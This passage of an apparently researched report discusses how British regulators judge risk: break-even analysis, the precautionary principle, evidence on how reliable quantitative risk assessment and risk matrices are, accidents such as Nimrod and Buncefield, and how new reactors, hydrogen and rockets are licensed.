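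Farber also complains that the method encourages all-or-nothing decisions. The US Justice Department's proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons passed the break-even test so easily that commentators asked for stricter standards, but the department refused. British law gives operators less room to make such decisions, because they must adopt every reasonably practicable measure. After fitting a second alarm, the tank's operator has to consider a third. Each new alarm has less risk left to remove, so the operator can stop when even the highest estimate of the next alarm's effect falls below the break-even probability.

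For cases like the gas store, Sunstein suggests that regulators say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. The three experts would then need to agree only on whether the building would prevent more than one accident in 10,000 years, not on a figure. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from quantifying the benefits. An operator could misuse it in that way by reporting a threshold every year and never collecting the data that would show whether the risk is above or below it.

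### The precautionary rule

If the experts still disagree, someone has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle, neither of which concerns cost. There must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the evidence must be too uncertain for the risk assessment to continue with confidence.

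In the withdrawn circular 39, HSE turned the second condition into a test of individual measures. In effect, an operator had to adopt a measure that looked sensible unless it could be confidently ruled out by cost-benefit analysis.

The break-even method makes this rule precise. An operator can rule out a measure only if the highest credible estimate of its effect is below the break-even probability. The gas store would need its containment building, because one expert's estimate is five times the break-even probability. The rule is demanding, but it would let the operator reject moving the store to an uninhabited island for £2 billion. The break-even probability for that move would be 1 in 100 a year, and even the most pessimistic expert thinks accidents are much rarer than that.

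HSE still relies on the framework in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, but that document's approach to uncertainty is looser than the withdrawn circular's. HSE constructs credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible depending on how uncertain the science is, and chooses controls to suit them. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it very strictly. It asks for more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, and considers banning an activity whose benefits cannot justify its risks.

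These describe how HSE makes its own decisions, and they do not oblige an operator to adopt every measure that the science cannot rule out. In a prosecution, the reverse burden of proof in section 40 has much the same effect as such an obligation. Before an accident, an inspector who wants the operator to build the containment building has less written support than the circular once provided.

Any precautionary rule needs a limit on what counts as a plausible danger, or people could demand safeguards against anything they can imagine. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind government proposals, sets such limits for departments. It ranks a record of the harm itself as the best evidence, followed by harm from something similar and then a strong theoretical argument. Weak evidence is not enough on its own. A department must show that it is unlikely to be able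 to assess the risk properly before it is too late to act, and must review its decision as knowledge improves. HSE adds that a lack of evidence of risk does not prove safety, though it may be some evidence of safety if people have looked hard and for a long time.

### When nobody knows what the measure would do

The break-even probability applies to the reduction a measure achieves, not to the probability of an accident. According to an article in Slate on security spending, the benefit of a safety measure depends on the probability of an accident, the loss it would cause, and how much the measure reduces either. Experts might agree on the probability and the loss but know nothing about how much the measure would reduce them.

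Suppose everyone accepts that the gas store will have a serious accident once in 4,000 years. If the building would contain every accident, it prevents one in 4,000 years and the operator must build it. If it would contain only one accident in ten, it prevents one in 40,000 years, which is below the break-even rate of one in 10,000 years. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* gives a similar example, in which a security policy would pay for itself only if it made attacks a hundred times less likely. Analysts rejected the policy because they thought it unlikely to work that well.

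Analysts can still rule a measure out by assuming it removes the risk completely, which UKOPA's slides call the simplest approach. The same assumption cannot show that a measure is required, because an expensive measure might not reduce the risk at all.

The precautionary rule does not solve this problem. Adopting a remedy that is known to work wastes only money if the danger turns out not to exist. But if the remedy is uncertain too, adopting it may also give people false confidence, and they may stop looking for something better.

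### When a measure moves the risk

A safeguard can also create a new danger. HSE mentions fans that blow toxic vapour out of a workshop towards the neighbours, and a ban on one solvent that leads firms to use a worse one. The formula then has to include the added harm.

At its break-even probability, the containment building prevents harm valued at £50,000 a year (£500 million ÷ 10,000). Suppose that it also traps leaking gas, causing one extra explosion in 2,000 years that kills 20 workers. This adds harm valued at £25,000 a year, so to break even the building would have to prevent one major accident in about 6,700 years instead of one in 10,000.

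If nobody can estimate the added danger either, the method no longer gives a single threshold. The precautionary rule also gives conflicting answers, because the operator cannot rule out that the building saves 200 neighbours or that it kills 20 workers. In the withdrawn circular, HSE told inspectors to count added risk to other people only to the extent that the operator controlled it. This simplified the analysis, but it let an operator improve its own figures by moving a danger to someone else's premises.

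### When the loss has no limit

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. The table uses the same £20 million cost, 40-year life and factor of 10 as the gas store, and changes only the number of deaths.

| Deaths in the worst accident | Loss (L) | Break-even probability, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | £500 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20,000 | £50 billion | 1 in a million |
| 2 million | £5 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
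| 8 billion | £20,000 trillion | 1 in 400 billion |

Engineers can sensibly argue about whether a building prevents one accident in 10,000 years, but nobody can say whether a measure reduces the yearly risk by 1 in 400 billion or not at all. If the loss has no upper limit, for instance because it includes everyone who would have lived later, the break-even probability falls to zero. The operator must then adopt every measure that has any effect, whatever it costs.

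An operator can then no longer use the test to decide when to stop adding safeguards. With the petrol tank, each new alarm left less risk for the next one to remove, until the remaining risk was too small to matter. With an unlimited loss, any remaining risk matters, so an operator with a hundred safeguards is as far from finishing as an operator with one. The precautionary rule makes this worse, because nobody could ever confidently rule a measure out. Some measures would be both required and forbidden. For example, an automatic shutdown system that might prevent a catastrophe might also, in some unlikely circumstance, cause one.

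HSE's framework deals with extreme cases outside the ALARP test. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood", and its framework would rule out an activity that could cause them unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. A ban removes the need to decide how much protection is enough, but the operator still has to decide this if the government allows the activity anyway, as it might with frontier AI.

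Putting a ceiling on the loss, or ignoring risks below a certain probability, could restore a stopping point. But the ceiling would be arbitrary, and the probability limit would require the estimate that nobody can make. Farber mentions a different approach, the safe minimum standard, under which decision-makers reject any course of action known to be dangerous. An operator could meet this standard without putting a price on the catastrophe, but only if somebody already knew which courses of action were dangerous.

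## How reliable calculated risks and expert judgements have proved

The break-even method and the precautionary rule both rely on experts to say how large or small a risk might be. If the actual risk is outside the experts' range, an operator can apply either one correctly and still leave out a measure it should have adopted.

A single plant's safety record can't reveal such an error. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that if analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that they were right. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000 years, the plant would have a 96% chance of having no accident in those forty years.

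Researchers have therefore tested whether different people who assess the same plant reach the same answer. Agreement would not prove them right, but if two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 30.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Commission part-funded a test of this kind between 1988 and 1990. The eleven teams reached very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). A second exercise, called ASSURANCE like the paper, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes.

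*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams assessed the same real ammonia store. The teams included HSE, the consultancy DNV and research bodies from five other countries. The site had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and road tankers. The teams had the same documents and visited the site together, but each used its own methods. Six calculated how often accidents would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

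The organisers gave every team the same list of eleven accidents. When the teams' first frequency estimates differed greatly, the organisers specified some basic facts, such as the length of each pipe, and asked for new estimates.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks, first attempt | Once in 50 million years | Once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks, shared facts | Once in 1.25 million years | Once in 220,000 years | 6 |
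| Road tanker's unloading arm fails, first attempt | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| Road tanker's unloading arm fails, shared facts | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| Road tanker bursts, first attempt | Once in 670 million years | Once in 4.3 million years | 150 |
| Road tanker bursts, shared facts | Once in 670 million years | Once in 210,000 years | 3,100 |

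Most of the disagreement about the pipe concerned facts that the plant's staff could have supplied. One team assumed that ammonia flowed through it for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. An operator assessing its own site should not make that mistake, so a real assessment would probably be more reliable than the first-attempt figures suggest.

The estimates for the unloading arm are more troubling. One team split the failure into four causes: a mechanical break, the tanker moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It could find failure data only for the mechanical break, so it guessed the frequencies of the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. The other five estimates all put the failure at less than once in 160,000 years. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the first team's higher figure as an outlier. But Ellis's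 study team at the sulphur dioxide site was worried about a tanker driving away with its hose attached, and a team that leaves out such a cause gets a lower estimate even though the plant is no safer.

After the second attempt, the highest and lowest estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100 for four of the eleven accidents, and by a factor of between 6 and 100 for the rest. In HSE's explosion example, a tenfold change in frequency was enough to change whether the company had to buy a new reactor vessel. On this evidence, two competent teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about a borderline measure.

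Calculated consequences varied too, which matters because Miller rejects calculated frequencies but trusts models of how gas spreads. The teams estimated that ammonia from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of the people exposed at distances ranging from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ruptured ship's tank, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much ammonia would dissolve in the water. The teams also disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the steel tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof.

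Gas dispersion models can at least be compared with measurements. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports on 21 teams that modelled ammonia releases from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Their predicted peak concentrations spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measured values, and teams using the same model usually got different results. However, most models met the usual standard of accuracy when given appropriate inputs, so the user's choices seem to matter at least as much as the model.

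### What the teams agreed on

All seven ASSURANCE teams found the most important hazards, even though they looked for them in different ways. The six that calculated frequencies also ranked the accidents in much the same order. For example, four put the failure of a ship's unloading arm first. This supports using QRA to prioritise hazards, even when the frequencies themselves are unreliable.

Adding up the risks from many accidents also hid some of the disagreement. Five teams produced comparable maps of the risk to someone living near the plant. Three teams put the line marking a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year at average distances of 530, 545 and 565 metres from the plant, and the other two put it at 125 and 1,310 metres. The distances for the 1 in a million line varied only by a factor of two. For planning where to allow new houses, that is a much better result than the table suggests, although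 three teams could agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

The seventh team came closest in the exercise to testing an argument without probabilities. It rated the bursting of a road tanker among the most likely accidents because only one or two failures would cause it. The other teams generally rated it among the least likely because that kind of failure is very rare. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that counting barriers is not enough without also judging how good each one is. This is evidence against crude qualitative assessment, but not against an argument like Miller's, which traces how each barrier would work in each scenario, because no team tried one.

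Rae and colleagues reviewed these exercises and a later one, and found differences of up to six orders of magnitude. They reject the claim that QRA gives accurate totals, but think that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems. They suggest that several conflicting assessments of one plant might each reveal something useful. They also warn that many flaws in QRA are equally present in assessments without numbers.

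### How people fill in risk matrices

The most common alternative to a full calculation is the risk matrix, the grid Mullins and Patel's solvent team used to score its accidents. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices as the tool of choice when there is little or no data.

In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox proved that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. His examples included cases where tossing a coin would do better. In an invented example of this kind, a two-by-two matrix is split at a 50% chance and a £500,000 loss. A risk below both values is rated "low", a risk above both "high", and any other risk "medium".

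| Risk | Chance | Loss | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| B | 70% | £50,000 | £35,000 | Medium |
| C | 10% | £650,000 | £65,000 | Medium |

Risk A is the largest but has the lowest rating, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would always get the order wrong. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this problem is worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. Major hazards normally follow that pattern, and HSE built it into ARICOMAH, its tool for estimating societal risk.

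Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested for this error using infections from blood transfusions, where the severe infections were rarer than the mild ones. They confirmed that the error occurs but found its practical scope limited. They advised people to use a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

Cox's proof assumes that people put each risk in the correct cell. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that they often do not. Different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same leisure and travel hazards, even after long reflection. Engineers assessing a familiar plant might do better, but the ASSURANCE specialists also disagreed about what "likely" and "catastrophic" meant. Their severity categories matched well, however, even though some teams sorted accidents by the amount released and others by how far the gas would travel.

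Oil-industry practitioners in the audience defended risk matrices as good communication tools, despite their flaws, after the decision analyst Bratvold attacked matrices at an event covered in *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that matrices lead people into the wrong conversation. A matrix can get a team talking about a hazard, but it becomes dangerous when someone later records the coloured square as proof that the risk is low. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists justifying a proposal among their common uses.

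### Assessments that start from the answer

HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a 2003 research report (RR151), illustrates common mistakes with 26 case studies. One mistake is to carry out an assessment to justify a decision already made. Another is the "reverse ALARP" argument, in which an operator uses cost-benefit analysis to defend removing an existing safeguard.

Some of the other mistakes involve numbers, such as using unsuitable failure data. In the non-numerical ones, operators copied a generic assessment when the site needed its own, left out the workers who knew the job, or hired consultants and then ignored the results. HSE chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often assessments go wrong.

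The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how serious such mistakes can be. On 2 September 2006 the patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside the fuselage, and the bay had no fire detection or extinguishers.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident for the government in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its part with 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly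 checking it. The ministry's project team then had to settle the remaining hazards, and it classed the fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, as "tolerable".

That rating relied on a judgement that fuel leaks there were "improbable", meaning they would affect one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The RAF's own inquiry found about 40 fuel leaks a year across the fleet between 2000 and 2005. Not all of them were near the duct, but anyone who had looked up the number of leaks would have had to question the rating, without needing a sophisticated model.

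The thirty years of flying were also weak evidence, because a fleet that loses an average of one aircraft to fire every 50 years has a better than even chance of losing none in any 30-year period.

### When good practice is wrong everywhere

The Nimrod team did its job badly. A false belief shared by the whole industry was part of the problem at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire.

On the night of 10 December 2005 a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol when the tank's gauge stuck. It had stuck 14 times since August. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the level got too high, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Staff did not know what the padlock was for, and nobody had fitted one. Petrol overflowed for more than half an hour, and early next morning the vapour exploded. The blast injured 43 people and wrecked nearby offices, which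 were almost empty because it was a Sunday.

The depot had the two layers of protection that a code might require, but neither worked. An inspector comparing the depot with good practice on paper would have found that the switch was present. To discover that it didn't work, the inspector would have had to ask how staff tested it and how they knew it was working after the test.

Operators and regulators following good practice had also misjudged the explosion. They planned for a large pool of burning petrol as the worst credible accident at such a depot, set the planning zones around the depot accordingly, and did not expect petrol vapour to explode violently in the open. The official investigators found that existing methods would have predicted a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in the car parks nearby, whereas the damage suggested 700 to 1,000. A QRA using those methods would not have revealed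 the danger either. But petrol vapour had exploded after tanks overflowed in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and Naples in 1985, so a wider search of past accidents would have given some warning.

New standards in 2007 and 2009 called for automatic systems to prevent overfilling, independent of the gauge and built to a recognised reliability standard, and for stronger walls to contain spills. HSE also changed its advice on building near large petrol depots. The 2009 guidance included a method for estimating how often a tank would overflow, so a calculation became part of good practice.

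A mistake in a code can affect every site that follows it, whereas a mistake in one operator's calculation may affect only that operator. But an industry can correct a code once for everybody. It took the explosion at Buncefield to bring better protection to depots that had never had an accident.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that the failings of the Nimrod safety case are inherent in the safety case method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complains that supporters of safety cases have offered little evidence that they work.

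Haddon-Cave accepted much of the first criticism but kept the method. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", and wanted them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the equipment. John Rushby, a computer scientist who studies safety-case arguments, recommends that reviewers search for reasons an argument might fail. Defenders of British practice can add that ONR already asks operators to look for weaknesses through its question "What more could be done?", though this helps only if someone answers it honestly. BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard, but the project team still classed it as tolerable.

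The second criticism is harder to answer. Offshore operators have written safety cases since the Piper Alpha disaster, but Britain also moved offshore safety to a new regulator at about the same time, and companies fitted better equipment. If accidents fell, nobody could say how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

Leveson prefers the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which requires physical evidence that critical parts of a submarine meet strict requirements. The Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years between 1915 and 1963, and has lost none certified under SUBSAFE since. This is much stronger evidence than any available for safety cases. But submarines and their crews' training changed as well, so, as with safety cases, the improvement may not be due to the programme alone.

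Rae and colleagues found no controlled test of whether quantitative risk assessment (QRA) improves safety more than assessment without numbers. The few studies that compared predictions with outcomes covered frequent events, typically failures in part of a larger system. Accident inquiries cannot make up for this lack of evidence, because they examine the arguments that failed and seldom those that led an operator to fit a valve and prevent a fire.

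Regulators could collect better evidence by pooling records from many plants. Among 1,000 similar plants that each ran for 40 years, a true rate of one accident per plant in 1,000 years would produce about 40 accidents, while a rate of one in a million years would probably produce none. HSE and its partner agencies already hold the safety reports for Britain's larger chemical sites. They could compare the reports' predictions with the leaks and fires that followed, and check whether sites that relied on good practice did any worse.

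## What replaces good practice when a technology is new

Pooled records help only where many similar plants exist. A first-of-a-kind technology has no operating record and no established good practice, so regulators who normally start with good practice have to decide what else they will accept.

Few technologies are entirely new. A research report for ONR defines something as novel if it is the first of its kind or differs markedly from what came before. ONR tells its inspectors that in novel cases good practice is usually only a starting point, and that the operator must argue in more detail from first principles.

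### Building an argument without a precedent

British regulators have handled new reactors, hydrogen in the gas network and space rockets in broadly the same way. To illustrate the steps, suppose the operator of the petrol tank wants to store a liquid fuel that no site has handled before.

1. Start from the nearest comparable technology and justify each difference. The operator goes through the petrol code line by line. If the new fuel ignites more easily, the code's distance to the nearest office may be too short.
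2. Where the code no longer applies, argue from first principles. The operator traces how the fuel could escape and catch fire, then works down the hierarchy of controls, beginning with whether the site needs this fuel at all.
3. Allow for ignorance with margins and independent layers, such as a thicker tank wall and a second shut-off that works on a different principle from the first.
4. Test on a small scale. The operator spills a few tonnes on remote ground and measures how far the vapour spreads.
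5. Go ahead in stages, with hold points at which work stops until the regulator agrees to the next stage. The operator might run the tank a tenth full for six months.
6. Revise the argument as experience arrives.

ONR calls the comparison of possible designs "optioneering". The operator begins with the safest option, scores the alternatives against weighted criteria, and records every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations. ONR expects more rigour where good practice is lacking. An inspector can check the record for options the operator missed, but the operator chooses the weights.

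Good practice borrowed from another technology can mislead if the two technologies are too different. Inspectors applied Sizewell B's lifting limit to a boiling water reactor, which has a fundamentally different design. Small-scale tests can also mislead, because a large cloud of vapour may behave differently from a small one.

Tests and stages also reveal little about rare failures. After 100 fillings without trouble, the operator can be 95% confident only that the chance of trouble is below about 3% per filling. The limits for major accidents are hundreds or thousands of times lower. A trial can show that the valve closes in time and the vapour spreads as predicted, but the claim that a disaster is very unlikely still depends on the reasoning that connects those facts.

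### New reactors

In the voluntary Generic Design Assessment (GDA), ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it. Step 1 is preparation, Step 2 is an assessment of whether the design is fundamentally adequate, and Step 3 is a detailed assessment.

The UK's Generic Design Assessment of new reactors has been slow. According to ONR, the first round began in 2007 with four designs, and the vendors withdrew two of them partway through. The assessment of EDF and Areva's EPR finished in 2012. The assessment of Westinghouse's AP1000 finished in 2017, after a pause of several years, and that of Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor took from 2013 to 2017. All three designs were developments of familiar water-cooled types.

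Vendors of small modular reactors, which are meant to be built largely from factory-made parts, can stop after Step 2. GE Vernova Hitachi did so with its BWRX-300, whose Step 1 lasted about a year, as the Environment Agency's *GE Vernova Hitachi’s BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment* records. For Holtec's SMR-300, Step 2 alone ran from August 2024 to March 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300*. The Rolls-Royce SMR was already in Step 3 by then, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2026).

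In May 2026 the regulators revised the process and set a two-year target for assessing a design. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* explains that the two years exclude Step 1, which depends partly on how well prepared the vendor is. Vendors must meet stricter conditions before Step 2 or Step 3 can start, including a stable design and a full set of documents. The standards stay the same, and a single new framework is due by spring 2027. If the target covers both assessment steps, a vendor that moved at Holtec's pace would have four months left for the detailed assessment.

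A stable design is easier to assess, but developers of a new technology keep learning. NEI Magazine reports that the regulators assessed the BWRX-300 largely as it stood in March 2024, while the vendor kept developing it for projects abroad. Any later change that matters to safety will need its own justification.

Some companies now skip GDA and apply directly for a site licence. ONR can license a design whose details are unfinished, but it must be confident that the design is suitable for deployment. It can also impose legally binding hold points, and it will not release the one that holds back nuclear safety-related construction until it has information equivalent to Step 3 of GDA.

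In May 2026, ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW also published *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*, a joint policy on using the work of foreign regulators. Previously, a vendor had to show that material it had prepared for another country's regulator met British expectations. The British regulators will now ask the foreign regulator directly how it reached its judgement. They may use its findings as evidence but cannot simply adopt its decision, because international conventions require Britain to have an independent nuclear regulator. How much they check depends on how much of the foreign assessment they can see, how closely the other country's standards match Britain's, and how important and novel the feature being assessed is.

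The policy describes two earlier cases. For its SMR-300, Holtec planned to use standard fuel and control rod assemblies that reactors around the world already use and the US regulator had assessed. ONR mainly checked that the SMR-300 would keep them within their proven limits. The BWRX-300's reactor building was a harder case because its modular steel-composite construction was new to British reactors. The Canadian and US regulators had assessed this feature together, and Canada had licensed construction of a BWRX-300 in April 2025. ONR rated the feature's importance to safety as high and its novelty as moderate. It sampled the foreign findings, held workshops with both regulators and examined topics they had not covered. It also accepted that the design codes they had used were relevant good practice in Britain.

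The policy therefore saves the most work on components that differ little from existing ones. As novelty and importance increase, ONR moves towards a full assessment of its own. Two regulators also provide less reassurance when they assess a feature jointly than when they reach the same answer separately.

ONR still wants numerical risk estimates when a nuclear technology is new. It generally expects a new plant to meet the upper limits on risk as a minimum and to aim for the lower ones where reasonably practicable. The joint policy acknowledges that novelty reduces confidence in risk estimates, so ONR also examines the engineering more closely.

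### Hydrogen in the gas network

Britain's gas regulations allow almost no hydrogen in the public network, so there was little evidence of how modern boilers, cookers and pipes would behave with more of it. HSE granted exemptions from the limit so that the HyDeploy project could supply homes with gas containing up to 20% hydrogen.

HSE's *Safe Net Zero 2025* (2025), a conference programme, shows developers producing the missing evidence in stages. HyDeploy ran hydrogen-blending trials at Keele and Winlaton. The gas company SGN then tested hydrogen in a high-pressure pipeline at Grangemouth to learn which existing pipelines could carry it and at what cost. A further trial in Fife is intended to supply pure hydrogen to up to 300 homes for heating and cooking.

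A 2021 assessment for the government's Hy4Heat programme used numerical estimates to compare how many people hydrogen and natural gas would injure in their homes. It concluded that hydrogen could be as safe as natural gas if homes had extra valves to cut off an unusually large flow. Because people already live with natural gas, the comparison avoids the question of how much risk is tolerable in the abstract. But only the natural gas estimate could be based on decades of accidents in ordinary homes.

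HSE judged whether the evidence was good enough for the blending trials, while ministers decide whether to take hydrogen heating further. In 2023 the government dropped two larger trials, one at Whitby in Cheshire after local opposition and one at Redcar because too little hydrogen would be available. It made no finding about safety in either case, but the cancellations removed a chance to learn from many more homes.

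The people who produce this evidence and the people who judge it know one another well. One speaker at the conference had spent more than 30 years at HSE, where he helped develop policy on gas and pipelines. After retiring, he worked on HyDeploy's safety evidence and joined the board of the Fife trial. HSE's scientists are also developing partnerships with private companies and a 550-acre experimental site that will be used partly for work on hydrogen. This expertise is valuable and hard to find elsewhere, but an outsider might reasonably want someone unconnected with the trials to check the results.

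### Space launch

The Space Industry Act 2018 applies the ALARP test to rockets. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates spaceflight, may license a launch only if the applicant has taken all reasonable steps to make the risk to people not on board ALARP and the remaining risk is acceptable. Almost nobody had launched a rocket into space from Britain, so the CAA borrowed its standards. In the CAA's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* (2021), the limits on individual risk follow HSE's, and those on societal risk draw on HSE's figures and the rules of other countries that launch rockets.

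The United States and Australia limit "expected casualties", the average number of people a launch would harm, to one in 10,000 launches, and France limits them to one in 50,000. An applicant for a British licence must add up the risks of death or serious injury from every major hazard of the flight and give the total as a number, as the CAA (2024) explains in its guidance for launch operators. The applicant may estimate the likelihood of an accident from the records of similar vehicles. For hazards on the ground, a description in words is enough. The CAA does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis for flight or ground hazards.

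A company whose rocket has never flown can produce a defensible estimate of total risk if it keeps people away from the rocket's path. The table shows how rarely a failed launch may hurt anyone. It excludes harm from flights that go to plan.

| Chance that the launch fails | US and Australian limit | French limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One casualty per 100 failures | One per 500 |
| 1 in 10 | One per 1,000 | One per 5,000 |
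| 1 in 2 | One per 5,000 | One per 25,000 |
| Certain | One per 10,000 | One per 50,000 |

If the company assumes that its rocket will certainly fail, it no longer needs to know how reliable the rocket is, only where the debris would land and who would be there. Both are much easier to work out for a launch over open sea. techUK's *Institutions of Innovation* describes the same attitude to new rockets, which is to plan for "what happens when this fails" rather than treat failure as a remote possibility.

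The CAA's guidance also contains a warning about relying on words to rate risk. In an example of a toxic release on the launch pad, the applicant first records the risk as "low or minimal" because of its safeguards, but later rates it "very high" after considering what an explosion could do if the safeguards failed. A reader cannot tell which rating describes the risk with the safeguards in place.

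The CAA granted the first vertical launch licence to the German company Rocket Factory Augsburg (RFA) in January 2025, for flights from the SaxaVord spaceport in Shetland. The *Spaceflight Operator Licence for Launch of RFA ONE* (2025) normally requires the rocket to head roughly north, out to sea. Before every launch, RFA also needs written confirmation from the CAA that it has met four conditions, which cover insurance, data sharing, arrangements with other countries, and final plans for the danger area that match the safety case. None of these conditions concerns what the previous flight revealed, although RFA must separately keep its safety case under review.

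The licence allows ten launches a year, a limit that comes from the environmental assessment but also matters for safety. A neighbour exposed to a risk at the US individual limit of 1 in a million per launch would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from ten launches. That is within HSE's tolerable region and equal to Australia's annual limit.

Licensing has caused delays, though it is not the main reason Britain has so few launches. Stephenson Harwood's *Ready for lift off* reports that Virgin Orbit waited 15 months for its licence, which the CAA called "well within the expected timescales". MPs found that the CAA "got off to a slow start", and SpaceRef reports that licensing delays pushed back the original launch date of November 2022. The rocket flew in January 2023, but the mission failed when a dislodged fuel filter caused an engine to overheat, according to the IET's *Unnecessary bureaucracy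 burdening UK space sector, MPs warn*. The licence concerned danger to other people, not whether the satellites would reach orbit, so the failure did not discredit it.

SaxaVord's own licence took more than 22 months (Stephenson Harwood, *One small step closer*, 2024). RFA lost its first stage in a test fire before it received a licence (European Spaceflight, *RFA Granted Launch Licence for RFA ONE Debut from SaxaVord*). Nineteen months after RFA received the licence, its first launch was postponed again, with no new date (Shetland News, *First rocket launch from SaxaVord delayed further*, 2026). HyImpulse, another licensed company, expects to make a suborbital flight by spring 2027 (Shetland News, *HyImpulse ready for first suborbital flight from UK by spring next year*, 2026).

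### Impossible to pass, or too easy

Critics can object to whichever standard of evidence regulators set for a new technology. If regulators required the evidence that established plants can offer, they could not approve any new design, because that evidence comes only from operation. But accepting less makes them depend on the developer, which designs the plant, runs the tests and writes the safety case.

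New technologies can evidently pass this test, since the CAA has licensed rockets that had never flown and three small modular reactors have completed Step 2. But in each case something limited how much anyone had to take on trust. The rockets fly over the sea, the hydrogen trials involve a limited number of homes, and the novel reactor building follows existing design codes. A technology would be much harder to justify this way if its first trial could cause the worst damage it is capable of, wherever the trial took place.

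Dependence on the developer is the more serious problem. The CAA reviews a safety case broadly and then examines only the critical areas in depth (CAA, *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives*, 2026). It can carry out inspections or independent analysis where necessary. ONR also examines only a sample, and the foreign regulators whose findings it uses have largely read documents from the same vendor. A developer also does not always bear the full cost of being wrong. RFA's licence limits its liability to £10.5 million, about the value of preventing four deaths at UKOPA's figure, unless it breaks the rules or is grossly negligent. The government has interests of its own, having bought more than 25% of SaxaVord (Parsonson, *UK Government Investment Secures More Than 25% Stake in SaxaVord*, 2026).

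The best protection is to require developers to get a licence before anyone can be hurt. The CAA can be "not satisfied" because an applicant has supplied too little evidence, so it does not have to prove that a rocket is dangerous. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, whereas in a prosecution under the 1974 Act, doubt about whether a new technology poses a material risk helps the defendant.

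Weak evidence seems to lead to delay more often than refusal. The CAA describes its review as iterative, with applicants revising their safety cases until the demonstration is compelling. Reactor vendors have withdrawn partway through their own reviews. Delaying rather than refusing gives developers a fair chance to correct mistakes, but it leaves few published refusals to show others what falls short.

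### Who writes the new practice

Once a regulator has accepted an argument, the next developer can reuse it. ONR calls its technical guidance for GDA a "living document" and updates it with lessons from each assessment and as good practice changes, so the first developer helps to set the standard for its competitors.

Writing good practice for a new technology can take many years. HSE held its first hydrogen conference in 2017, and at the eighth, in November 2025, speakers were still discussing how far hydrogen installations should stand from other buildings and people. They came from Air Products, which makes hydrogen, and Gexcon, a safety consultancy with a new tool for calculating the distances. The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, a professional body, had led work on new standards for training heating engineers. Industry supplies most of the people who write the practice because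 few others have handled the technology.

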